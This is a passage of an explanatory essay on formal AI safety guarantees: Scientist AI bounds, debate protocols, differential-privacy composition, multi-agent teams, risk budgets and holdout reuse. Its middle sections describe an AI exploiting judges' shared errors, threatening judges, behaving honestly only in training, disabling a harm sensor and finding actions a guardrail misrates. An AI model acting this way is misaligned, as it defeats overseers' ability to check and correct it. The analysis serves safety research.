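They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000 errors. They present this as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

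Independence is doubtful, because a predictor that has learned one false rule, such as "warm, supportive messages are safe", could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in 10,000 in some band had learned such a rule, R_shell would be at least 1 in 10,000, and a C_bad of 1,000 would give a bound of 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in an appendix, noting that dangerous predictors may be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

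For C_bad, they argue that training gives dangerous predictors no advantage if it never rewards effects. Some could still become more common if they happened to share a feature that training favours for other reasons. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, for the same reason that passing current tests doesn't rule out future attacks.

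The probability in the theorem also works differently from the one in differential privacy, where a data holder adds fresh noise to every release. In the theorem, the main random event is the training run, and everyone then uses the resulting predictor. If that predictor turns out to be dangerous, querying it again doesn't give the operator another chance at a safe one.

The theorem doesn't cover harm from people misusing an honest predictor, or from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the ideal reasoner's beliefs, so it also misses hazards that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover hostile prompts, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Even a perfect predictor is safe only if its guardrail keeps the total risk from all its answers below the limit, and the developer has to establish separately that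 it does.

Still, this argument should get stronger as models improve, unlike METR's, which relies on the limits of Anthropic's models. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring a predictor closer to the ideal answers, leaving less room for dangerous errors. But nobody has built the full system, and the paper lists requirements for its data processing without giving a complete method.

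### Assumptions that a more capable AI could break

Greater capability doesn't help a prover guess a secret coin flip or avoid a random check, but it could help an AI change the conditions these theorems assume.

The debate theorems define the correct answer to each of the smallest claims as whatever the human judge would say, so the judge's mistakes count as correct. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which works well when people make different mistakes. But a capable AI could build its argument on mistakes that most people share. In the example with 99 papers, it would need 17 papers with a flaw that reviewers habitually overlook. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open problem, along with debaters who hide information in their subclaims. An AI that can persuade or threaten the judge could get a wrong answer without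 finding such an error.

Developers also have to decide when to hold the debates. If they use debate only in training, they check only the answers the AI gives there, and a model that can tell training from real use could be honest in training and dishonest afterwards. Running the 2026 protocol on an answer before anyone acts on it would solve this problem for that answer, but it would require perhaps hundreds of human judgements.

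The Bayesian bound depends on accurate records of harm. Suppose a factory's sensor records gas leaks. One theory defines harm as a leak, and another defines it as a recorded leak. The two make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so data can't distinguish them. If an agent disables the sensor, later data will favour the second theory, under which unrecorded leaks are harmless. The 2024 paper offers a partial solution, in which α is small enough that the guardrail keeps both theories until the first tampering. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering. But this requires the kind of caution that left the agent in the experiment with almost no permitted actions.

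The true theory must also be among those considered. In the 2024 framework, a theory describes both how the agent behaves and how the world responds, so a list of theories drawn up for today's agents might not include a correct description of a more capable agent.

Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for realistic problems, so developers would have to train a neural network to approximate it. But the inequality holds for every possible action only if the probabilities are exact. With an approximation, an agent can search for actions that the network wrongly rates as safe, and a more capable agent will find more of them. Bengio and colleagues described this as an unsolved problem in 2024.

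The Scientist AI's most vulnerable assumption may be that its training data are neutral. The theorem covers a single training run on a fixed set of data. Developers may train a later predictor on data that include records of what happened after an earlier one was released. The earlier predictor gains nothing in training from influencing those records, so it has no direct incentive to do so. But a widely used predictor would influence them anyway, and another AI system could plant false ones on purpose. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately manipulated data from the theorem.

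## Do guarantees add up over many uses and many systems?

The Scientist AI theorem covers one training run, and consensus sampling's bound covers one prompt. A popular model answers billions of prompts, often alongside other AI systems, so a developer needs to know how the individual bounds combine. In differential privacy, composition theorems turn the bounds for several releases into one bound for all of them.

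### Ten thousand releases

Suppose a statistics office publishes two counts from the same records, adding independent noise to each so that each has ε = 0.1. Changing one person's data can make any value of either count at most e^0.1 times as likely. Because the noise is independent, the probability of a pair of values is the product of their probabilities, so the change can make any pair at most e^0.1 · e^0.1 = e^0.2 times as likely. The general rule, called basic composition, is that the ε values add, and so do any δ values.

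For 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01, the total is 100. The permitted factor is then e^100, or about 10⁴³, which protects nobody.

In 2010, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved that the total is much smaller if the data holder accepts a small δ. Under this rule, advanced composition, k releases with parameter ε each have a combined parameter of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1),

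in the form given by *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023). With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ at one in a million, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.01, for a total of about 6.3. A proof by Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, roughly halves the second term and brings the total down to 5.8. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out the exact rate, which in this case gives about 4.9.

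| Releases at ε = 0.01 | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

Both rules are valid, so the data holder can use whichever gives the smaller total. Basic composition is better for a few releases. For larger numbers of releases, the advanced total grows roughly with the square root of k until the second term becomes larger than the first.

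A total of 6.3 is still a weak guarantee. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 1 percent sure of something about a person could end up 84 percent sure. To keep the total at 1 over 10,000 counts, the office would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 760 people to each count. Under basic composition, the standard deviation would have to be about 14,000 people.

### Why the losses partly cancel

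Suppose someone answers the same yes-or-no question 10,000 times, and each reply is independently truthful with probability 50.25 percent. That gives ε = 0.01 per reply. Each truthful reply raises the logarithm of the attacker's odds on the true answer by 0.01, and each false one lowers it by 0.01. On average, 5,025 replies are truthful and 4,975 are false, so the logarithm rises by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

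Chance adds to or subtracts from this, with a standard deviation of 1. Reaching the 100 that basic composition allows would require every reply to be truthful, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁹⁰⁰. Advanced composition excludes such outcomes from its bound and accounts for their probability in δ. The first term in its formula covers the chance variation, which grows with the square root of the number of replies, and the second covers the steady gain.

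Some cancellation is unavoidable in any differentially private procedure because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one. If a person's data makes some outputs more likely, it must make others less likely. Steinke proves that the average loss per release is at most ε²/2, which is 0.00005 in this example.

In practice, analysts choose new questions after seeing earlier answers. The bound still holds because the definition covers every dataset and every permitted question. Whatever the earlier answers were and whichever question the analyst picks next, the next release has fresh noise, its loss lies between −ε and ε, and its average loss is at most ε²/2.

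Dwork and colleagues let the attacker choose the databases too. In each round, the attacker names two databases that are identical except that one has junk in place of Bob's data. The attacker also picks a differentially private procedure and sees its output on one of the two. A single hidden choice, made at the start, decides whether every round uses Bob's data or every round uses the junk. The theorem limits how well the attacker can tell which it was. Bob can therefore bound his total privacy loss from a hospital, a bank and a census office, even if they never coordinate, as long as he knows how many releases they make and at what ε.

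### Definitions that assume a typical attacker

Data holders sometimes argue that they don't need to add noise because no realistic attacker could learn much from a release. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, give the example of an employer who asks its health insurer how many employees have a certain condition and is told 417. An employer who doesn't know how many other employees have the condition learns almost nothing about any one of them from this answer. But the employer had asked the same question the day before a new employee started, and was told 416. If nothing else changed, the two answers together reveal that the new employee has the condition.

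This is a differencing attack, like the two questions about Mr. X's sickle cell trait. Each count passes a test based on what a typical employer knows, but after the first count this employer knows more than a typical one. If the insurer had added noise, it might have reported 420 and then 415, and the difference would prove nothing. An employer that could keep asking and get fresh noise each time could average the noise away, so the insurer has to add more noise the more questions it answers.

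A procedure can also look safe against a typical attacker and fail completely after one harmless release. Suppose a database holds a yes or no for each of 10,000 people, and a procedure publishes the entire database if someone submits a list of 10,000 guesses with at least 5,250 right. If the data are random, blind guesses succeed about once in 3.5 million tries. But suppose the data holder has already published a randomised-response survey of the same people, in which each answer is right with probability 55 percent (ε of about 0.2). About 5,500 of the survey's answers are right, so an attacker who submits them as guesses almost certainly gets the whole database.

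*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure. Pufferfish is a family of privacy definitions in which the data holder lists the beliefs an attacker might start with. Suppose the secret is whether Bob has cancer, and a procedure publishes two databases, first one in which he has cancer and then one in which he doesn't. One is real, and the procedure draws the other at random from the attacker's assumed beliefs. After one run, the attacker can't tell which is real, so the measured leakage is zero. After two runs, the real database has appeared twice and the decoy has probably changed, which would reveal which one is real.

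These procedures are contrived. Bai and colleagues call theirs "pathological", but they also prove that a Pufferfish procedure's losses add up in the ordinary way only if it also meets inequalities like those of differential privacy. Definitions of this kind exist because differential privacy protects poorly when people's records are closely related, but their users still have to add a worst-case condition before they can safely publish twice.

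### AI bounds under repeated use

Advanced composition does not apply to most of the ratio bounds for AI. Differential privacy limits the ratio in both directions, which forces some losses to be negative. A quantilizer's bound only stops actions from becoming too likely. If a quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent of a trusted distribution, every action it can take is 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution. The loss is therefore ln 100 every time, so losses never cancel and the factors of 100 multiply in full.

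Consensus sampling, which returns an answer only if enough models find it likely, limits the risk of an unsafe answer to each prompt. Suppose the limit is ten in a million, which is ten times the average risk of the safe models. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is then at most 1 percent over 1,000 prompts, and the bound reaches 100 percent after 100,000. The bound again grows with the number of prompts, not its square root, because a safe answer doesn't undo an unsafe one. In differential privacy, δ adds up the same way.

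The safe models' own risk also adds up over those prompts, so the bound on the total is still ten times theirs. That tenfold bound does not hold when the harm comes from combining answers that are each safe. The factors then multiply, and a particular series of three answers can be up to 1,000 times as likely as from the safe models. Kalai and colleagues say their method does not cover harms that arise over several interactions. Their limit on hidden messages also adds up with repeated use, as the credit card example showed.

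Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition bound for the forbidden knowledge an attacker can gain. If each answer leaks at most ε bits on average, k answers leak at most

k · ε + (a term for dependence between the answers).

With ε at 0.1 bits, 20 answers can leak 2 bits even without the extra dependence term, enough to pick out the right option from four. The dependence term is zero if the answers are independent of each other once the attacker's prior belief is fixed. Otherwise it can account for most of the leak. Suppose one reply contains a random four-digit number and another contains the last four digits of the sum of that number and a secret four-digit code. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the code, so ε could be zero, but together they reveal all 13.3 bits of it, and the dependence term accounts for the whole leak.

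The theorem also assumes the attacker fixes all the questions in advance. The attack in the same paper works in rounds and uses earlier answers to write new questions, so the theorem's bound doesn't cover it. Differential privacy handles that case because each release is safe whatever the attacker already knows, whereas information censorship covers only the beliefs the developer listed.

A proved software rule, such as the payment tool's $500 cap, holds for any number of requests, but the proof covers only one tool. If a company gives two agents a tool each, together they can spend $1,000 and overdraw a shared account that holds $800, even though both proofs are correct.

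Permissions combine less predictably than money does. Suppose one verified agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, but can't send email. Another can read the shared folder and send email, but can't open the records. Neither can leak a customer's address alone, but together they can if the first copies the address into the folder and the second emails it. To rule this out, someone has to state a rule about how customer data may flow and prove that the whole system follows it.

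### Parts that stay secure in any surroundings

Cryptographers encountered this problem in protocols, the procedures computers use to exchange messages securely. Suppose an auction uses encrypted bids. Some encryption schemes hide a number but let anyone turn its encryption into an encryption of that number plus one. A rival can then turn someone's encrypted bid into one that is a dollar higher and win without learning the amount, so the auction fails even though the encryption's guarantee of secrecy holds.

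Ran Canetti's universal composability framework, published in 2001, sets a standard that prevents such surprises. The designer first describes an ideal version of the task, in which a trusted party carries it out. For the auction, this party receives each bid in private and announces only the winner and the price. The designer then compares two worlds. In one, the participants run the real protocol and an attacker interferes. In the other, they use the trusted party, and a program called a simulator tries to reproduce whatever the attacker could achieve in the first.

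An outside program, called the environment, chooses everyone's inputs, receives their outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker throughout. The protocol meets the standard if, for every attacker, there is a simulator such that no environment can tell the two worlds apart, except with negligible probability. The auction above fails because an environment would detect that a rival always wins by exactly a dollar.

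Canetti proved that a protocol meeting this standard can replace the trusted party inside any larger system, even with many other protocols running at the same time. The proof treats the rest of the larger system as one possible environment. If the replacement changed how the system behaved, that environment could be used to distinguish the protocol from the trusted party, which the standard rules out. As with post-processing in differential privacy, the designer doesn't need to know what the rest of the system will be.

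To meet the standard, the designer of each part needs an exact description of its ideal behaviour and a proof that holds in every environment, usually under assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The basic theorem also covers protocols that share secrets, such as keys, only if they are analysed together. Some tasks can't meet the standard without help. For example, two people who don't trust each other can't commit to hidden choices this way unless they have something like a random string that both trust.

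A payment tool could come close to this standard, because its ideal version is a ledger with a cap. An AI agent can't yet, because nobody has an exact description of how a good assistant behaves, and developers test agents in a limited number of settings. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose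 between safety and cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

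Much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task came from team members keeping to their assigned parts. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average across the five models, but the difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

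Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a trade-off between safety and cost, so the teams' lower safety scores generally came with lower costs. It still shows that a model's choices when it works alone are a poor guide to the choices of a team of its copies.

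In that study all the agents had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, in 77 scenarios where the users had to share something. It compared teams of these agents, which could message each other, with one coordinator acting for all the users. The table gives results for two of the five models. For the computing budget and the software release, the figures are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

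| What the users shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A deadline for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not received it before ordering. Larger teams had a separate problem with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

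These are mostly coordination failures, not catastrophes, and some were easy to fix. With stricter booking instructions, the clinic teams beat the coordinator, reaching 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5. But each fix suited one setting, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents from different users meet, nobody may be in a position to impose a fix.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether putting a different number in each agent's prompt would help groups of nine agents complete eight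 jobs. With one model, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs without numbers, 7.25 with different numbers, and 5.1 when all nine agents got the same number. Another model chose the same option every time, whatever number it was given.

The different numbers had an effect similar to that of fresh noise in differential privacy, where losses cancel because each release has its own random draw. Developers who combine several safeguards also need this kind of independence. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 1 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three. If the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spot, one in 100 could get past them, and an attacker who finds the blind spot gets through every time.

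## Can risk be budgeted the way privacy is?

Composition theorems let a data holder calculate how privacy losses combine and set a limit on the total in advance, called the privacy budget. Suppose a hospital sets a budget of ε = 1 for its patient records and uses basic composition, under which losses add. It could publish ten counts at ε = 0.1 each, with noise that has a standard deviation of about 14 people per count. It could instead use 0.5 on one important count, which reduces that count's noise to about 3 people, and still publish five others at 0.1. Once the total reaches 1, the hospital permanently stops answering questions about those records, because it can't take back the answers it has given.

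### Questions that nobody planned

Analysts seldom know at the start how many questions they will ask. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out that the older composition theorems let analysts choose each question after seeing the previous answers, but only if the data holder had already fixed the number of questions and the privacy loss (ε) of each one. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst keeps asking until an answer exceeds some value. That could take a few questions or millions, so nobody can state the total privacy loss in advance.

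Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter tracks the privacy loss so far and cuts off access before the total exceeds a fixed budget. A privacy odometer works without a fixed budget and gives an upper bound on the loss so far after each release. With high probability, all of these bounds are correct.

Adding up the ε values works for both tools, even if the hospital chooses each ε as it goes along. The bound is no looser than if it had fixed every ε in advance. *DDUO* (2021), which describes software that does this bookkeeping, makes the same point.

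Advanced composition is harder to adapt, because its bound has a small probability of failing. An analyst who decides when to stop can wait until chance has pushed the loss unusually high, so a bound that rarely fails after exactly 1,000 questions may fail more often when the analyst picks the stopping point. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that matches advanced composition except for somewhat larger constants. They also prove that an odometer sometimes has to do worse, because its readings must hold at every moment. The extra factor is at most √(log log n) for n people, or about 1.6 for a million, ignoring constants.

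### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

A risk budget works the same way, but with probabilities of harm in place of ε. It relies on the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds because the sum counts every outcome in which any of the events happens, and counts some outcomes twice when two of the events happen together.

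Suppose a government accepts a 1 percent chance that AI causes a specified catastrophe in the next ten years, and five developers share the allowance equally. Each gets 1 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.02 percent a year. A developer might then assign 0.01 percent to misuse, 0.006 percent to misalignment and 0.004 percent to theft of its models.

Unlike multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, adding probabilities doesn't understate the total risk when the risks aren't independent. If the 50 yearly risks in the example are independent, the true total is 0.995 percent, only slightly below the bound. If they share a cause, the total could be much lower.

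Developers will change their plans, and a simple filter can handle that too. A regulator could approve a new model only if its risk, given everything that has happened so far, fits within what remains of the 1 percent, and then deduct that risk from the budget. The expected number of catastrophes equals the average total risk deducted, which never exceeds 1 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be higher than the expected number, so it stays within the budget whatever models developers build.

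The regulator also has to decide when to count a model's risk against the budget. Counting it yearly makes sense when a developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw published weights. If they carry a risk of 0.001 percent a year for 50 years, the developer has committed everyone to 0.05 percent on the day of release, which is two and a half years' allowance. A ten-year budget would record only a fifth of that and leave the rest to later budgets.

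### Risks that have to keep falling

If the five developers keep using their full allowance, their total risk reaches 10 percent after a century. Any constant yearly risk eventually exhausts any budget, but a risk that keeps falling may never do so. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves each year, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … percent, which never reaches 2 percent.

To keep the total risk under 1 percent for all time, the developers could start at 0.1 percent each, five times the constant allowance, and halve that every year. By the fourth year, each would be allowed only 0.0125 percent, which is below the constant allowance. Their models would be becoming more capable over the same period, so safeguards would have to improve faster than the dangers grew.

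The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to all threats to humanity's long-term future. In a passage from his book *The Precipice*, quoted in the post *what is existential security*, he calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future". At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the risks would add up to 10 percent, and the chance of surviving them all would be about 90.5 percent. Ord thinks that such a decline may be easier than it sounds, since better institutions reduce the risk in many centuries at once and there may be only a limited number of new dangerous technologies. The post adds that a constant risk is acceptable if it is small enough and the future is finite. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion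 years.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators of aircraft, power stations and rockets already use numerical limits on risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) review these limits and ask whether AI should have them too.

| Risk | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that prevents an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |
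| A nuclear plant's killing a member of the public (UK), "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| The same, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million | Plant-year |
| Debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket combined (US) | 1 in 10,000 | Launch |

The allowance of 0.02 percent is lax by the standards of other industries. It permits a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe each year, while British regulators consider the risk of a single death from a nuclear plant unacceptable at half that level. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite accept a yearly probability of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion.

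Most of these limits are rates, though, so they don't cap the total risk. At one failure in a billion flight-hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year has up to a 1 percent chance of such a failure each year, and one that flies ten times as much has up to a 10 percent chance. A limit per AI model would likewise let the total risk grow with the number of models.

The rocket limit is closer to a budget. US regulators used to limit each of the three hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one. The operator can now reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce.

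For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose limits on how much a decision may raise the probability of a stated harm. For example, a developer might release a model only if doing so raises the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. They advise against letting such a limit decide releases by itself for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend that developers instead work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed the limit, then test for that capability.

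*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants to improve its models' coding can assign more of the budget to cyberattacks. The paper uses an invented example to connect the budget to tests. If a model scores 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach level 3 on RAND's security scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If five developers each used that whole tolerance, the yearly chance of such damage could reach 5 percent, so limits that are reasonable for each company can add up to a high risk for everybody else.

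*CENTRY* (2026) instead divides an AI system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and continually updates an estimate of how much each is using. This resembles an odometer, but it measures the current level of risk, and an odometer would also have to include past risk. A system could stay within its budget every year while the chance that it had caused harm at some point kept growing.

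### What developers and laws put in numbers

Developers have mostly quantified the size of a catastrophe but described its acceptable probability only in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the section on accepting risk sets no maximum probability. The company compares a model's abilities with three descriptive tiers, adds unspecified safety margins and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized" before release. OpenAI was rewriting that policy by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the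 Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) says its current policy involves Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But in the August report, Anthropic states its main claims about misalignment in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which can't be added up and checked against a ceiling. A trust that oversees the company can now request an outside review of these reports, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

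In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) graded five companies on whether they had defined a tolerable level of risk as severity multiplied by probability. xAI scored 50 percent and the other four scored zero. All five scored zero on having a process for choosing that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 percent on a related question just for saying it intended to quantify risk. A year later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

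Laws follow the same pattern. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which uses similar figures to define a catastrophe but lets developers decide what probability is acceptable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is easy to check but only loosely related to harm. The EU's accompanying code of practice, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asks developers to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, so each company chooses its own level.

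OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In favor of quantifying risk, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that numbers are easier to break down and add up than words, but accepts that they are only as valid as their assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that numbers show where experts disagree, since one expert who calls a risk low may mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

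### Who keeps the account?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the total risk allowed. Without a stated limit, developers still accept some risk on everyone's behalf whenever they release a model. Regulators in other industries have mostly copied existing limits, though some started from risks that people already accept, such as driving, or compared costs with benefits. Maritime regulators measured benefits by company revenue, a measure that would miss much of what society might gain from AI, such as scientific discoveries.

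Developers may already have exceeded any low limit on total risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards. They put it above 5 percent for every risk and above 10 percent for five of them. Because these probabilities add up to more than 145 percent, the union bound places no useful limit on the total risk. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such estimates may be too rough to use in a risk budget, but they suggest that meeting a 1 percent limit would require drastic change.

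Competition makes a risk budget harder to keep. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six large companies indicate they consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But suppose five developers are each about to release a similar model, and any one of these would create a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Each expects the others to go ahead, so each records no added risk. The recorded total is then zero, while the actual risk is at least 0.1 percent. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead all developers to behave recklessly.

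A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning the combined risk to the group and then dividing it among the developers, but it would need access to every developer's estimates. OpenAI has begun to argue for shared limits. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading companies, with governments changing incentives and helping with monitoring. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a later proposal that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each in a series of thresholds. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, but it did not specify how high the thresholds should be.

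A risk budget can also encourage developers to use all of it. A developer whose risk is 0.005 percent a year has no reason to improve if the limit is 0.02 percent, and may treat the difference as room for a riskier product. British safety law addresses this with two limits. Between them, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague and say it can stifle innovation, but it gives companies a reason to stay well below the upper limit.

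The incentive to understate risk may be more serious. If a limit decides whether a company can sell its product, the company gains from a low estimate, and the uncertainty about AI makes a low estimate easy to produce. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps and asking separate assessors about each. An assessor who sees only one step of a biological attack can't easily steer the final figure. But if five assessors each halve their estimates, the final figure, which comes from multiplying them together, falls by a factor of 32.

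The best argument for a budget is that companies face the same temptations without one. A company that has spent heavily on a model will be inclined to find its risk acceptable, however large it is. If the limit is set in advance, the dispute is about the size of the risk rather than the acceptable level, and outsiders can check claims about the size against evidence. With a common unit, people can also see when a company spends millions to remove a tiny risk while leaving a larger one alone.

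### A test set with a budget

Developers can use a privacy budget to protect their test sets without changing its mathematics. A developer normally keeps some test items, called a holdout set, out of the training data to measure how a model handles new cases. The first measurement is sound, but each time the developer adjusts the model after seeing the score, the model may become better suited to those particular items.

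Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model that each refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests, and tests them all on the same 400 held-out requests. If the scores vary independently by chance, the best version will score about 97.7 percent. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the reported failure rate will be about 2.3 percent, less than half the true rate of 5 percent.

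Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised an algorithm called Thresholdout to limit this effect. The developer can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each version, the algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the version's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
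2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 4 percentage points plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

When the algorithm returns the training score, the developer learns only that the training and holdout scores are close. The developer learns more when the scores differ, so only those answers use up the budget. With n holdout items, a noise scale of σ and a budget of B, the whole process is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn). For 10,000 items, a noise scale of 0.01 and a budget of 10, ε is 0.2.

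Here, the guarantee protects the individual test items. Changing one item barely affects the probability of any answer, so whatever the developer builds from the answers can't depend much on the particular items in the set. Building a model from the answers is post-processing, so the guarantee holds whether the developer is a student or an AI agent that runs thousands of experiments a day. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of queries that use up the budget grows more slowly than n².

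In their main experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 percent accuracy. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed correlated with the label, in the same direction, in both sets. About 500 attributes would pass that check by luck. When the analyst combined 500 of them into a single predictor, its accuracy appeared to be over 63 percent on both sets. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good predictor.

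An outside auditor could hold the safety test items and run the algorithm, so a developer could check many versions without gradually training to the test. If the auditor prefers to give only verdicts, it could use a second method that Dwork and colleagues describe, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of failures. If the limit is two failures, 100 submissions can produce only about 5,000 different sequences of verdicts. An error with a one-in-a-billion chance on a fresh test therefore has at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance on the hundredth submission, however the developer used the earlier verdicts.

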